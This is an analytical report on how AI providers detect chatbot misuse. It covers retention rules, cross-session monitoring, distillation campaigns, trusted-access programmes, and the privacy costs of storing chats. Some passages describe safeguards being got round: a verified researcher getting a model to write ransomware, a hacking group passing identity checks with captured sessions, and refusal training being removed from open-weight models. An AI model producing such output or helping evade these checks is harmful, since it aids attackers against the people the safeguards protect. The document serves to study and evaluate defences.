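The day after the announcement, Microsoft was reportedly limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to PYMNTS. In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), Forrester objected that the rule overrode ZDR agreements companies had already negotiated and gave them no way to opt out. Forrester also noted that a White House order used the same 30-day period, and warned that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" were now close together. That comparison is weak, because the order concerns early government access to models, not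 to customers' conversations.

Anthropic defended the rule in its August risk report. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes the company admitting that the rule would probably be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt it too. Anthropic still called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

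The following week, OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to look for patterns across conversations while preserving ZDR. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and later, in another conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. OpenAI therefore agreed that a provider sometimes needs to connect conversations, but not that it has to be able to read them.

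A day later, Reuters reported that Anthropic would let business customers keep the data on their own cloud systems. Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, after consulting more than 100 companies. It acknowledged that many, especially in regulated industries, had struggled to use models that required storage. Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR. According to Anthropic's help page, which also names Fable 5.2, the exemption applies to organisations that Anthropic notifies.

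It isn't clear whether the 30-day minimum will remain. Reuters' source said customers would still have to keep the data for 30 days, while The Stack reports that they can follow their own retention policies. Anthropic refers only to a "rolling window" of traffic.

The exemption is hard to reconcile with a report that called storage essential less than three weeks earlier. In the same announcement, Anthropic maintained that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it was "not sufficient". It also warned that thieves were stealing business customers' credentials, and that these thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. The exempted companies could be victims too. Large, identified companies with their own security teams are presumably less risky than anonymous users, so a temporary gap may be reasonable. But Anthropic evidently decided that it could go without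 this "essential" protection for a time to keep those customers.

### What did the extra storage catch?

The rule affected only zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers who wanted the strongest models, because Anthropic already stored consumer chats and ordinary business traffic.

The operations in Anthropic's September report are poor evidence for the rule because, apart from one case of illicit distillation, they all involved models that the rule doesn't cover. The Iranian malware developer used free Claude accounts, whose chats Anthropic stored anyway. The most relevant case is probably the platform for virologists that hid its customers' requests behind zero data retention, but it doesn't show how much more Anthropic would have found with 30 days of text.

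The August risk report comes closer to direct evidence. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company had seen people use a compromised account or key to attack the customer it belonged to, and had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This supports cross-session detection, which means finding misuse by analysing many conversations or accounts together. But "several" is vague, and Anthropic must have found these attacks in traffic it could store, so they don't show how many similar attacks it was missing under ZDR.

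Neither Anthropic nor anyone else appears to have published detection figures from before and after 9 June. The most useful figures would be how many serious cases Anthropic found in traffic that would previously have been under ZDR, and how many of those it could have recognised from a single exchange. The exempted customers allow a comparison, because Anthropic stored their Fable 5 traffic for up to twelve weeks and then stopped. It could report how many stolen keys or attacks it found among them during that time. Finding none wouldn't prove that storage was useless, since these customers are probably safer than most, but it would make the claim that storage is "essential" harder to defend.

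### Is 30 days long enough?

Thirty days of stored conversations would cover some of the operations in earlier sections but not others. An affiliate of the ShinyHunters criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks. The attack on Mexican government agencies lasted about seven weeks, and the French agency's fake news network ran for at least eleven weeks. The Chinese hackers who attacked Vietnamese targets used Claude for nine months.

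A provider can recognise an operation from part of its records. The dating-app studio generated about 170,000 messages a day, so one afternoon's records might have been enough. A provider that keeps records only briefly will mainly miss people who work slowly. Someone who sets off one flag a month will have nine after nine months, but usually only one in any 30-day period, so a rule that requires five flags would never catch them.

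Anthropic avoids part of this problem by keeping flagged content for up to two years. But after 30 days, it deletes the exchanges that looked innocent at the time, and the argument for storage is that the significance of such exchanges may become clear only later. If a security firm reports an account two months after an attack, investigators may find a few flagged requests without the surrounding exchanges that would explain what the user was doing.

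Older records also help when instant scanning has failed. When Anthropic discovered that contractors had been using Claude without its biological classifiers, it ran a newer model over the transcripts it still had. Excluding authorised attempts to attack the model, this flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no concerning misuse in them. The gap had lasted eleven months, so Anthropic could have rechecked less than a tenth of it with only 30 days of stored text, and none of it with ZDR.

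### Would a shorter record do as well?

A monitor can take earlier requests into account without storing everything that people wrote. The smallest useful record is a running score for each account, which rises as mildly suspicious requests accumulate. The score is little help when each request scores close to zero. The Moscow manager's requests for quotes, for example, would have kept the total near zero, however many there were.

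TwinGate's lists of numbers preserve more of the meaning, and it got its results without storing the text of any request. The per-user memory that Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested did store text, but it kept at most 30 prompts per user, from users who had sent up to 400. Both results suggest that a provider could delete most of what it stores and still detect many divided tasks. Both systems still have to scan every message to decide what to keep.

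A written summary might work even better. One line could record that a user was looking for German magnetometers through a Chinese distributor for a Russian buyer, and a later check could connect it with the rest of the manager's purchases. Anthropic already uses models to summarise interactions, then analyses the summaries together. But each summary is written before it is clear which details will matter. It might describe a chat with a dating persona as a friendly conversation about hobbies and leave out the script that thousands of other personas were also following.

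The full text of a conversation matters most after something has raised suspicion. A reviewer who has only a summary can't tell whether the model misunderstood a joke or a piece of fiction, and a banned user would have trouble proving that it did. Anthropic's claim that stored data reduces false positives is therefore plausible, although the company hasn't published a figure for that either. Storing conversations also allows a better classifier to recheck them later.

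None of these studies compares full text, selected prompts, summaries and scores on the same traffic. Anthropic could make that comparison using the operations it has already uncovered. It could give its detectors only the summaries or the scores and count how many operations they still find.

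## Do targeted methods find more?

No published study appears to compare bulk scanning with targeted methods for finding chatbot misuse. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) reviews research on related problems. It finds that papers on content moderation report practical details, such as alarm thresholds and policy wording, more explicitly than most papers on fraud. The details it lists do not include how a case was first discovered.

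The indirect evidence suggests that targeted methods are better at finding organised groups. When providers name a method, they credit tips and investigations more often than automated detection, as in the influence cases. The evidence is much weaker for people acting alone, who may give investigators no reason to look at them. Many of the targeted searches also relied on conversations the provider had already stored, and some on its automated flags.

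*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), a study of social media bots, is the closest thing to a direct test. It compared detectors that read an account's posts with detectors that used only 24 facts about the account, such as its age, profile completeness and name structure. The account facts alone worked about as well as the facts and the text together. They worked just as well after the researchers rewrote the bots' posts to resemble human writing. A language model can do this rewriting at very little cost, but it doesn't change facts such as the account's age.

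This result may not carry over to chatbots. The detectors only had to decide whether an account was a bot, whereas most chatbot misusers are real people with real accounts. A hacker using a customer's stolen key also inherits that customer's history.

### Tips from outside

A provider that receives a tip can look for a specific account, group or server, which largely avoids the base-rate problem. A tip can also include evidence that isn't in any chat. In the Central African radio station case, Anthropic credits researchers at All Eyes on Wagner with independently confirming who was involved.

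The drawback is that someone outside the company has to notice the misuse first. Propaganda is public, but a team designing a missile has good reasons to hide its work. Anthropic points out that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes by studying recovered hardware and public sources. By then, the weapon usually already exists. Anthropic shares its findings with governments, but it doesn't say that a government tip started any of its weapons or influence cases.

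A tip to one company can also come from another company's monitoring. Anthropic found the Kenyan user through OpenAI's tip about returning users, whom OpenAI had most likely found through its own monitoring. A count of tips therefore can't show that the industry could have done without scanning.

### Account signals and 151 million exchanges

Account signals include payment details, network addresses, sign-up patterns and the timing of requests. They have worked best against illicit distillation, in which a company trains its own model on answers collected from a rival's.

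Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which together exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which is harmless by itself. The campaign became visible only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

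Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses and request metadata, which is information about a request other than its text. Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic used the metadata to trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and also matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen the same groups on their own services and confirmed some of the findings.

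In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns, the largest by operators affiliated with Alibaba. It gives these figures for five companies:

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May–July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two groups |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May–July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
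| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not stated |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

These cases show that account signals can identify who is behind a campaign, but often late. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and presented this as an early detection, but MiniMax had already collected over 13 million exchanges. The Alibaba campaign reached 151 million exchanges, more than nine times as many as the three February campaigns combined. Even at its peak rate of nearly three million a day, that would have taken about 50 days. Anthropic doesn't say when it first noticed the campaign, so it may have watched part of it to identify the operators.

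Bans didn't work for long either. When Anthropic removed the first group of Alibaba accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second group. Proxy services sell access to such accounts, and one service ran more than 20,000 at once. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together.

Distillation is unusually easy to catch with this method because it takes an enormous number of requests, and therefore many accounts with something in common. Someone planning an attack alone needs only one account, which can be registered under a real name and paid for with an ordinary bank card. The Alibaba figures provide almost no evidence about whether account signals would find that person.

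Account signals also identify an account's owner, who may not have written the messages. In ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One customer, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to find out whether one person was behaving abnormally. The metadata pointed to Moonshot, and the surveillance was visible only in the content of the messages.

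A suspicious signal can lead to an identity check instead of an immediate ban. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic began asking some users for government-issued identification in April. It can now require this when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. An innocent user can clear up the suspicion but must hand over a passport or driving licence to do so. A criminal may also be able to pass the check, using someone else's documents. One hacking group in Anthropic's September report relayed victims through a genuine identity check and captured the verified session.

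### Investigators and the six weapons cases

Investigators can also start with a kind of activity or an institution and search for accounts that fit, as Anthropic did in its 30-day review of biology research. They appear to have found most of its conventional-weapons cases this way:

| Project | What Anthropic credits | How far the work had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Guided rockets and missiles, Yemen | Internal investigation | Rocket test-fired, apparently without success |
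| Anti-torpedo system, China | Internal investigation | Proposal of over 200 pages; parts of the control software |
| Attack drone swarm, Russia | Internal investigation | Software tested in simulation; code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| Radar jamming and attacks on air defences, China | Internal investigation | 12 versions of a targeting program with about 16 modules |
| Purchases for Russian defence customers | Not stated | Supplier searches, tender documents and an order described as already shipped |
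| Intelligence on microwave weapons, China | Not stated | Dozens of sessions; a 23-page report for leaders |

Four of the six cases therefore count as successes for investigators, but "internal investigation" doesn't explain what first made someone suspicious. In the radar-jamming case, Anthropic linked the user to Chinese military research partly through "content flagged by our safeguards". Its safeguards had also blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests, which would have given investigators an obvious place to start. Bulk scanning may have contributed to both cases, and perhaps to all four.

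The drone case shows why investigators need to see content. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian team and found that eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. In the ninth, the team had Claude help write software that could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. Shared network addresses might have connected the accounts, but they couldn't have shown which one was being used to build a weapon.

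All six investigations ended after the users had received substantial help. Only the drone project has a published start date, mid-May 2026. Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted up to August, so the project ran for at most about three and a half months. That was long enough to train an image-recognition program on footage of fighting in Ukraine.

Three of the cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. These may be the places where people most often misuse Claude for weapons work, or the places where investigators looked hardest. A targeted search tends to confirm the suspicions that prompted it, and it would probably miss a weapons designer with an ordinary account in Belgium. A classifier that scans everyone's messages would also check that person's, but it raises false alarms.

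### Trusted access

Under trusted access, unlike the other methods, the provider checks users' identity and purpose before they do anything suspicious. It gives sensitive capabilities only to users it has checked and blocks everyone else more strictly.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" to explain why OpenAI asks who the user is. Either a programmer or a thief might make that request.

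OpenAI began the programme in February with automated identity checks. In April it added levels for people willing to prove they work in cyber defence, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports. Individual members have needed a physical security key to log in since September, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Those without one go back to standard access. For biology research, OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits their institution's mission, according to its *Trusted access for biology research*.

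Anthropic started with a small group of organisations that maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company acknowledges that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. Anthropic later released Fable 5 with the riskier security work blocked.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three levels for professionals:

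| Level | Main use | Who can join | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Identity check; decision usually within two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Background checks and evidence of professional testing |
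| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | Review with the US government |

A similar programme covers the life sciences. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, its first participants enrolled in partnership with the US government.

Vetting should make bulk scanning more accurate for everyone else. Suppose that 10,000 people ask for exploit code, one of them is a criminal, and a classifier flags them all. Only one flag in 10,000 is right. If vetting then approves 90% of the harmless people but only 5% of criminals, about 1,000 harmless people remain outside the programme, and there is a 95% chance that the criminal does too. On average, about one flag in 1,050 is now right, roughly a tenfold improvement without any change to the classifier. The harmless people it approves are security professionals who would otherwise trigger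 the classifier every week.

The drawback is that a criminal who gets approved faces weaker safeguards. Graham Helton, a security researcher who passed Anthropic's check, found the access easy to misuse. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, he writes that the process "wasn't exactly robust" and that Claude Opus 4.7 would still write ransomware. He was testing an earlier version of the programme. Since October, Anthropic has required much more evidence from people who want to do offensive work, but an individual can still get Defense Access with a photo ID, a description of the work and some basic account security.

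The new rules also limit how long a stolen key works. Members with Defense Access must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use long-lived keys at all. The ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen key for about three weeks. Under the seven-day rule, that key would have stopped working within a week, though the thief could have taken the replacement if they still had access to the victim's systems.

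Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) proposes another way to reduce the risk. A company can build a tool that runs the model in the background and gives customers only the finished product, such as a list of suggested repairs. Customers never write a prompt, so there is much less to misuse or monitor. This suits narrow jobs like repairing software, but not the open-ended questions most people bring to a chatbot.

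Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published results for these programmes. The useful figures would be how many applicants they rejected, how many approved users they later caught misusing the models, and how many attacks began from approved accounts. The argument for trusted access is good, but without these figures there is little evidence of how well it works.

### How much each method depends on the others

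Anthropic requires most members of its Cyber Verification Program to let it store their data, so that it can watch for misuse after the identity check. Organisations with an exemption can use the programme internally under zero data retention. If an employee of one of these organisations turns out to be a criminal, Anthropic will have no conversations to search, even though these organisations are among the customers with the loosest safeguards.

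Targeted investigations can also start with a bulk flag. One blocked grant application led investigators to the virologists' platform. Investigations in turn improve the scanning. After the weapons cases, Anthropic introduced new classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. It also built automated detection for the behaviour of the Central African propagandist, whom it had found through a tip.

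It therefore makes little sense to give each case to one method and compare the totals. A provider would learn more by recording which cases each method could have found without the other. It could then use the overlap to estimate how many cases both had missed, as biologists do when they estimate the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches:

N ≈ B × T / M

Suppose that bulk scanning found 60 dangerous accounts (B) and targeted methods found 40 (T), including 20 that scanning also found (M). Scanning caught half of the accounts that targeted methods found, so it probably caught about half of all dangerous accounts, which puts the estimated total (N) at about 120. The two methods found 80 different accounts between them, so they missed about 40.

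The estimate is reliable only if the two methods find accounts independently. Suppose investigators looked at ten of the 20 shared accounts only because a classifier had flagged them. Excluding those ten, investigators found 30 accounts, ten of which scanning had also flagged. The estimated total rises to 180, including 100 that both methods missed. The true number could be higher still, because a careful user may escape both methods for the same reasons. These numbers are invented, but a provider that recorded what triggered each case could do the calculation with real ones.

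### The precedent of US phone records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' phone calls, including who called whom and for how long, but not what they said. It kept the records for five years. Analysts started each search from a phone number they already suspected, and in 2012 they used fewer than 300 such numbers. Because the NSA combined bulk storage with targeted searches, its program is a closer precedent for storing everyone's chats than for running a classifier over them.

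The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent US government agency, reviewed the programme with access to classified material. Its chairman presented the report to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014). The board did not find "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

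The law allowed the FBI to obtain records relevant to an investigation, but the board concluded, in a passage Techdirt quotes, that the programme "bears almost no resemblance to that description". The board was not unanimous, but a separate group of presidential advisers agreed that the programme had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that investigators could readily have obtained the same information in time with ordinary, targeted orders.

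Six months later, PCLOB was much more positive about the Section 702 programme, which collects the calls and emails of particular foreigners outside the United States. PCLOB identified about 30 cases in which the programme had revealed previously unknown terrorists or plots. Section 702 is targeted but still large. It targeted about 89,000 people and organisations in 2013, and it also collects messages from Americans who communicate with them.

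The comparison supports targeted methods, with two qualifications. First, the ordinary orders would have worked because phone companies already kept call records for their own purposes, so the targeted alternative also needed stored data. Second, Section 702 gave analysts the content of messages, while the phone programme gave them only call records. That may explain part of Section 702's success, and a chatbot provider that scans everyone has the content too. The clearest lesson is that outsiders need to check whether such programmes work. The NSA had defended the phone programme as vital, and the public learned otherwise only when outsiders with access to the secret files checked its cases one by one. No one has done a similar review of a chatbot company.

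### The precedent of child abuse images

Scanning for child sexual abuse images is the best example of bulk scanning that regularly finds crimes, but it makes many mistakes even under favourable conditions.

In 2021 the European Union passed a temporary exemption from its privacy rules so that messaging services could voluntarily scan for these images. Many of the resulting reports reach European police through the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In 2024 Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from the centre and judged that 99,375 of them (48%) did not involve a crime under German law. The scanning still produced over 106,000 relevant reports in Germany that year.

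Each report in the 48% passed someone's private material to the police without revealing a crime. The software didn't necessarily misidentify the images in those reports, because a correctly identified image can still be legal in Germany. The European Commission reviewed the exemption in 2023 but couldn't reach a firm conclusion about whether the scanning was proportionate, partly because companies and governments had supplied incomplete figures that it couldn't compare.

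A precision of about 52% is far higher than any in the earlier calculations for rare threats, mainly because programs can match known images and reviewers don't have to guess at anyone's plans.

Matches with known images produced most of Anthropic's reports to the American centre in the first half of 2026. About 1% of the reports (193) concerned grooming, trafficking, an imminent risk to a child or similar offences, where a reviewer has to interpret what someone is doing. These cases may be rarer on Claude, but they are also much harder to detect.

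A provider can search for some of the prompts that people reuse, but it can't match a new intention against a database. Alibaba's operators inserted the same prompt into every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and the user in Kenya reused one template for politicians and shops. Once investigators have found such a prompt, a program can search everyone's traffic for copies with few false alarms. This bulk scanning resembles image matching, and an investigator has to find the first example, so it would not have recognised the first request from a would-be poisoner.

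### Models that no provider can see

Bulk and targeted methods both require a provider that can see the user's activity. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model privately, because its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer then has no account to ban or log to search, and a skilled user can undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

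Some users already combine Claude with local models. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban didn't affect it. The Chinese user who built the radar-jamming software had also connected it to a model on an internal network. In both cases, Anthropic could see the project only while the user was working on it with Claude.

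Stricter monitoring can push users towards models with less of it. Zhipu first tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Users could also switch to an open-weight model, which would have no outside monitoring.

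The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by some months. Scanning can therefore delay access to a dangerous ability, but only briefly if the gap stays this small. OpenAI predicted in February that models with strong hacking skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and gave this as a reason to give defenders its own models first.

Distillation may narrow the gap further. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's answers to help train three generations of its Qwen models, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained this way. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its work, but the safety concern is reasonable. If a company trains on a closed model's answers and then publishes the weights, people can use some of the closed model's abilities where its provider can't see them.

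Finding these users requires evidence from outside the chat. A tip-off and a large quantity of castor seeds led police in Gujarat to the doctor accused of preparing ricin. Both clues would have existed even if the doctor had run a model on a laptop instead of using ChatGPT.

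## What does scanning cost users in privacy?

A program that scores a message and then discards it can cause a mistaken refusal or ban, but it does little other harm to privacy. Most of the documented harms require storage, because people can only read, leak, steal or demand what a company has kept.

Companies store most consumer chats, mainly so that users can return to them. Misuse detection adds more privacy risk when a chat would otherwise be deleted. Christakis notes that companies can usually store even "temporary" and "incognito" chats for a short time for security and abuse prevention. OpenAI also keeps many business customers' prompts for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse.

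| Harm | If the provider classifies chats but doesn't store them | If it stores chats but doesn't classify them |
|---|---|---|
| Staff or contractors read chats | Very unlikely | Possible |
| Someone steals or leaks chats | Live messages can leak, but there are no old ones to steal | Possible |
| A court orders disclosure | No old chats to disclose | Possible |
| Police or intelligence agencies demand records | Account details and any saved flags | Possible, including the chats |
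| The provider bans an innocent user | Possible | Less likely |

### What people tell chatbots

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) examines real conversations with OpenAI's models, which users had agreed to share in return for free access. Details that could identify someone appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. A user who pastes in a whole letter may not think about the names in it. People also discussed their sexual preferences and drug use, and a program that looks only for names and addresses would miss these disclosures.

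Those models are long out of date, and people who agree to share their chats may not be typical. But later research also suggests that many users don't understand the risk. Christakis cites a study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of chatbots' privacy risks.

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined six American developers' policies from May 2025. All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, some kept chats indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats. The policies are also hard to follow. OpenAI's rules, for example, were spread over at least six documents.

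In February 2026, Christakis found the same default at all five services studied: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. On at least two of them, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down could undo a user's opt-out from training for the whole conversation. OpenAI had also begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT that could draw on past chats. Christakis describes the overall problem as "structural opacity" rather than abuse.

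For a consumer who keeps the default settings, misuse scanning is one more use of text that the company already stores and reuses. It affects privacy more for someone who has turned those other uses off.

### The people who read the chats

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full. The contractors rate ChatGPT's answers so that OpenAI can improve them, for example by making the chatbot less flattering. The project shows that people read private chats, but it doesn't show that misuse scanning is the reason, because the contractors aren't looking for misuse.

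The contractors reportedly reading ChatGPT conversations don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it admits that some sensitive details get through. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. OpenAI says on its privacy filter page that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers.

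Meta's contractors had described similar exposure a year earlier. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, reports that users gave the company's chatbots private details, including their real names.

Someone who worked with the ChatGPT prompts told Cox that users probably wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. 404 Media, which published Cox's report, asked OpenAI where it tells users about this. OpenAI didn't answer, but pointed to a help page after publication. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were.

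Staff who investigate misuse probably read fewer people's chats than these contractors do, but they learn more about each person because they can see which account the messages came from and review its history. If dangerous users are as rare as in the earlier calculations, nearly everyone whose chats they read is harmless.

Christakis recommends telling users, where feasible, when a company escalates their conversation for review. Immediate notice would warn a real attacker, but a company could wait until it has cleared the user. People would then at least learn that a stranger had read their messages, and the number of notices would show how often this happens to harmless users.

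### Leaks and thefts

The clearest example of exposed chat logs is from January 2025, when researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories.

Other leaks did not involve a provider's stored logs. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) describes how ChatGPT's Mac app saved conversations unencrypted on users' computers, so a hacker who got into the computer could easily read them. *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet* (Belanger, 2025) reports that in autumn 2025 private ChatGPT prompts turned up in Google Search Console, which website owners use to monitor search traffic. King and colleagues also describe a feature that let search engines list chats users had shared with others. OpenAI removed it after a public backlash.

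A shorter retention period wouldn't have prevented any of these three leaks, but it would limit the damage from a break-in at the provider, because 30 days of stolen logs expose far less than two years of them. No theft of the logs that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keep for misuse detection appears to have become public. But such logs would be an attractive target, and a company can't make stolen conversations private again.

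### The lawsuit that stopped deletion

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, accusing it of training ChatGPT on the newspaper's articles without permission. The Times and other publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work, and the evidence was in users' conversations.

In January 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether the company could instead separate out or anonymize the chats users had asked it to delete. By 13 May, OpenAI had not said it would do this without a court order. That day, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered it to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

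OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, along with business customers who used the API without zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI had to keep API logs indefinitely instead of for 30 days, so records meant partly for catching misuse became possible evidence in a copyright dispute. The order didn't affect ZDR customers, because OpenAI had no logs of their prompts to preserve.

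OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. But the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires the company to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving chats from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers named.

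The publishers also wanted to read conversations from the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the dispute. The publishers asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later proposed to search those 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, because even unrelated chats could help show whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair.

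In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision. OpenAI had relied on a case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein found that ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest because they had given OpenAI their messages voluntarily. He also found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's limits on who could use the data gave users enough protection.

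Two months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the Times, the Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reports. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of removing so much from the 20 million chats that they were unusable. They also allege that before the lawsuit OpenAI had already built a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations to study copying from other authors.

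OpenAI accuses the Times of trying "to invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with this case", according to the Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, blames OpenAI's own practices: "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data". Both have a point. The publishers did seek the conversations of millions of uninvolved people, but they could do so only because OpenAI had kept them.

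A Washington Post review, republished by the Daily Herald, found a dozen court cases in two years that cited chatbot transcripts. In many of them, the police or an opposing party had found the transcripts on the user's own device, so deleting the provider's copy would not have helped the user.

### Police and intelligence demands

Government demands for ChatGPT users' data are growing quickly from a low base. OpenAI's report for late 2024, its report for late 2025 and its transparency page give these figures, with the number of requests that led to disclosure in brackets where the company lists it:

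| Period | Requests for the content of chats | Requests for other user data | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 13 (10) | 57 (43) | 1 (1) |
| July–December 2025 | 75 (62) | 224 (146) | 10 (1) |
| January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |

Requests for content rose elevenfold in a year and a half but still affected very few people. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts, or about one for every ten million users. The copyright case involved far more conversations, although without the users' names.

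Anthropic received only two requests for content in the same half-year, covering eight accounts, and supplied data for both. Its report also lists 20 requests for other data, such as names and email addresses. Anthropic supplied data for seven of them. ZDR doesn't protect that kind of data, because a company needs to know who its customers are.

Much less is public about demands from intelligence agencies. Anthropic reports US national security demands only as a range, and after a year's delay. For 2024 the range was 0 to 99, so the true number could be zero or several dozen.

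OpenAI's 62 disclosures of content covered an average of 1.4 accounts each, which suggests that police mostly asked about particular people. In a Colorado arson case, though, police obtained a broader warrant, which required Google to identify people who had searched for the address of the burned house. Police could use a similar warrant to make a chatbot company identify everyone who had asked about a certain poison. The company could comply only if it had stored the questions, or at least a record of which accounts its classifiers had flagged for that subject.

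Both companies require a valid legal demand before they give user data to a government, except in emergencies that threaten someone's life or physical safety. Anthropic may reject requests that are too broad or vague. In civil lawsuits, OpenAI (2026) says it will notify users before disclosing their data, where legally possible and appropriate.

### Wrongful bans

Of the five harms, classification can most easily cause a wrongful ban even if nothing is stored. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, though it doesn't say how many began with a misuse classifier.

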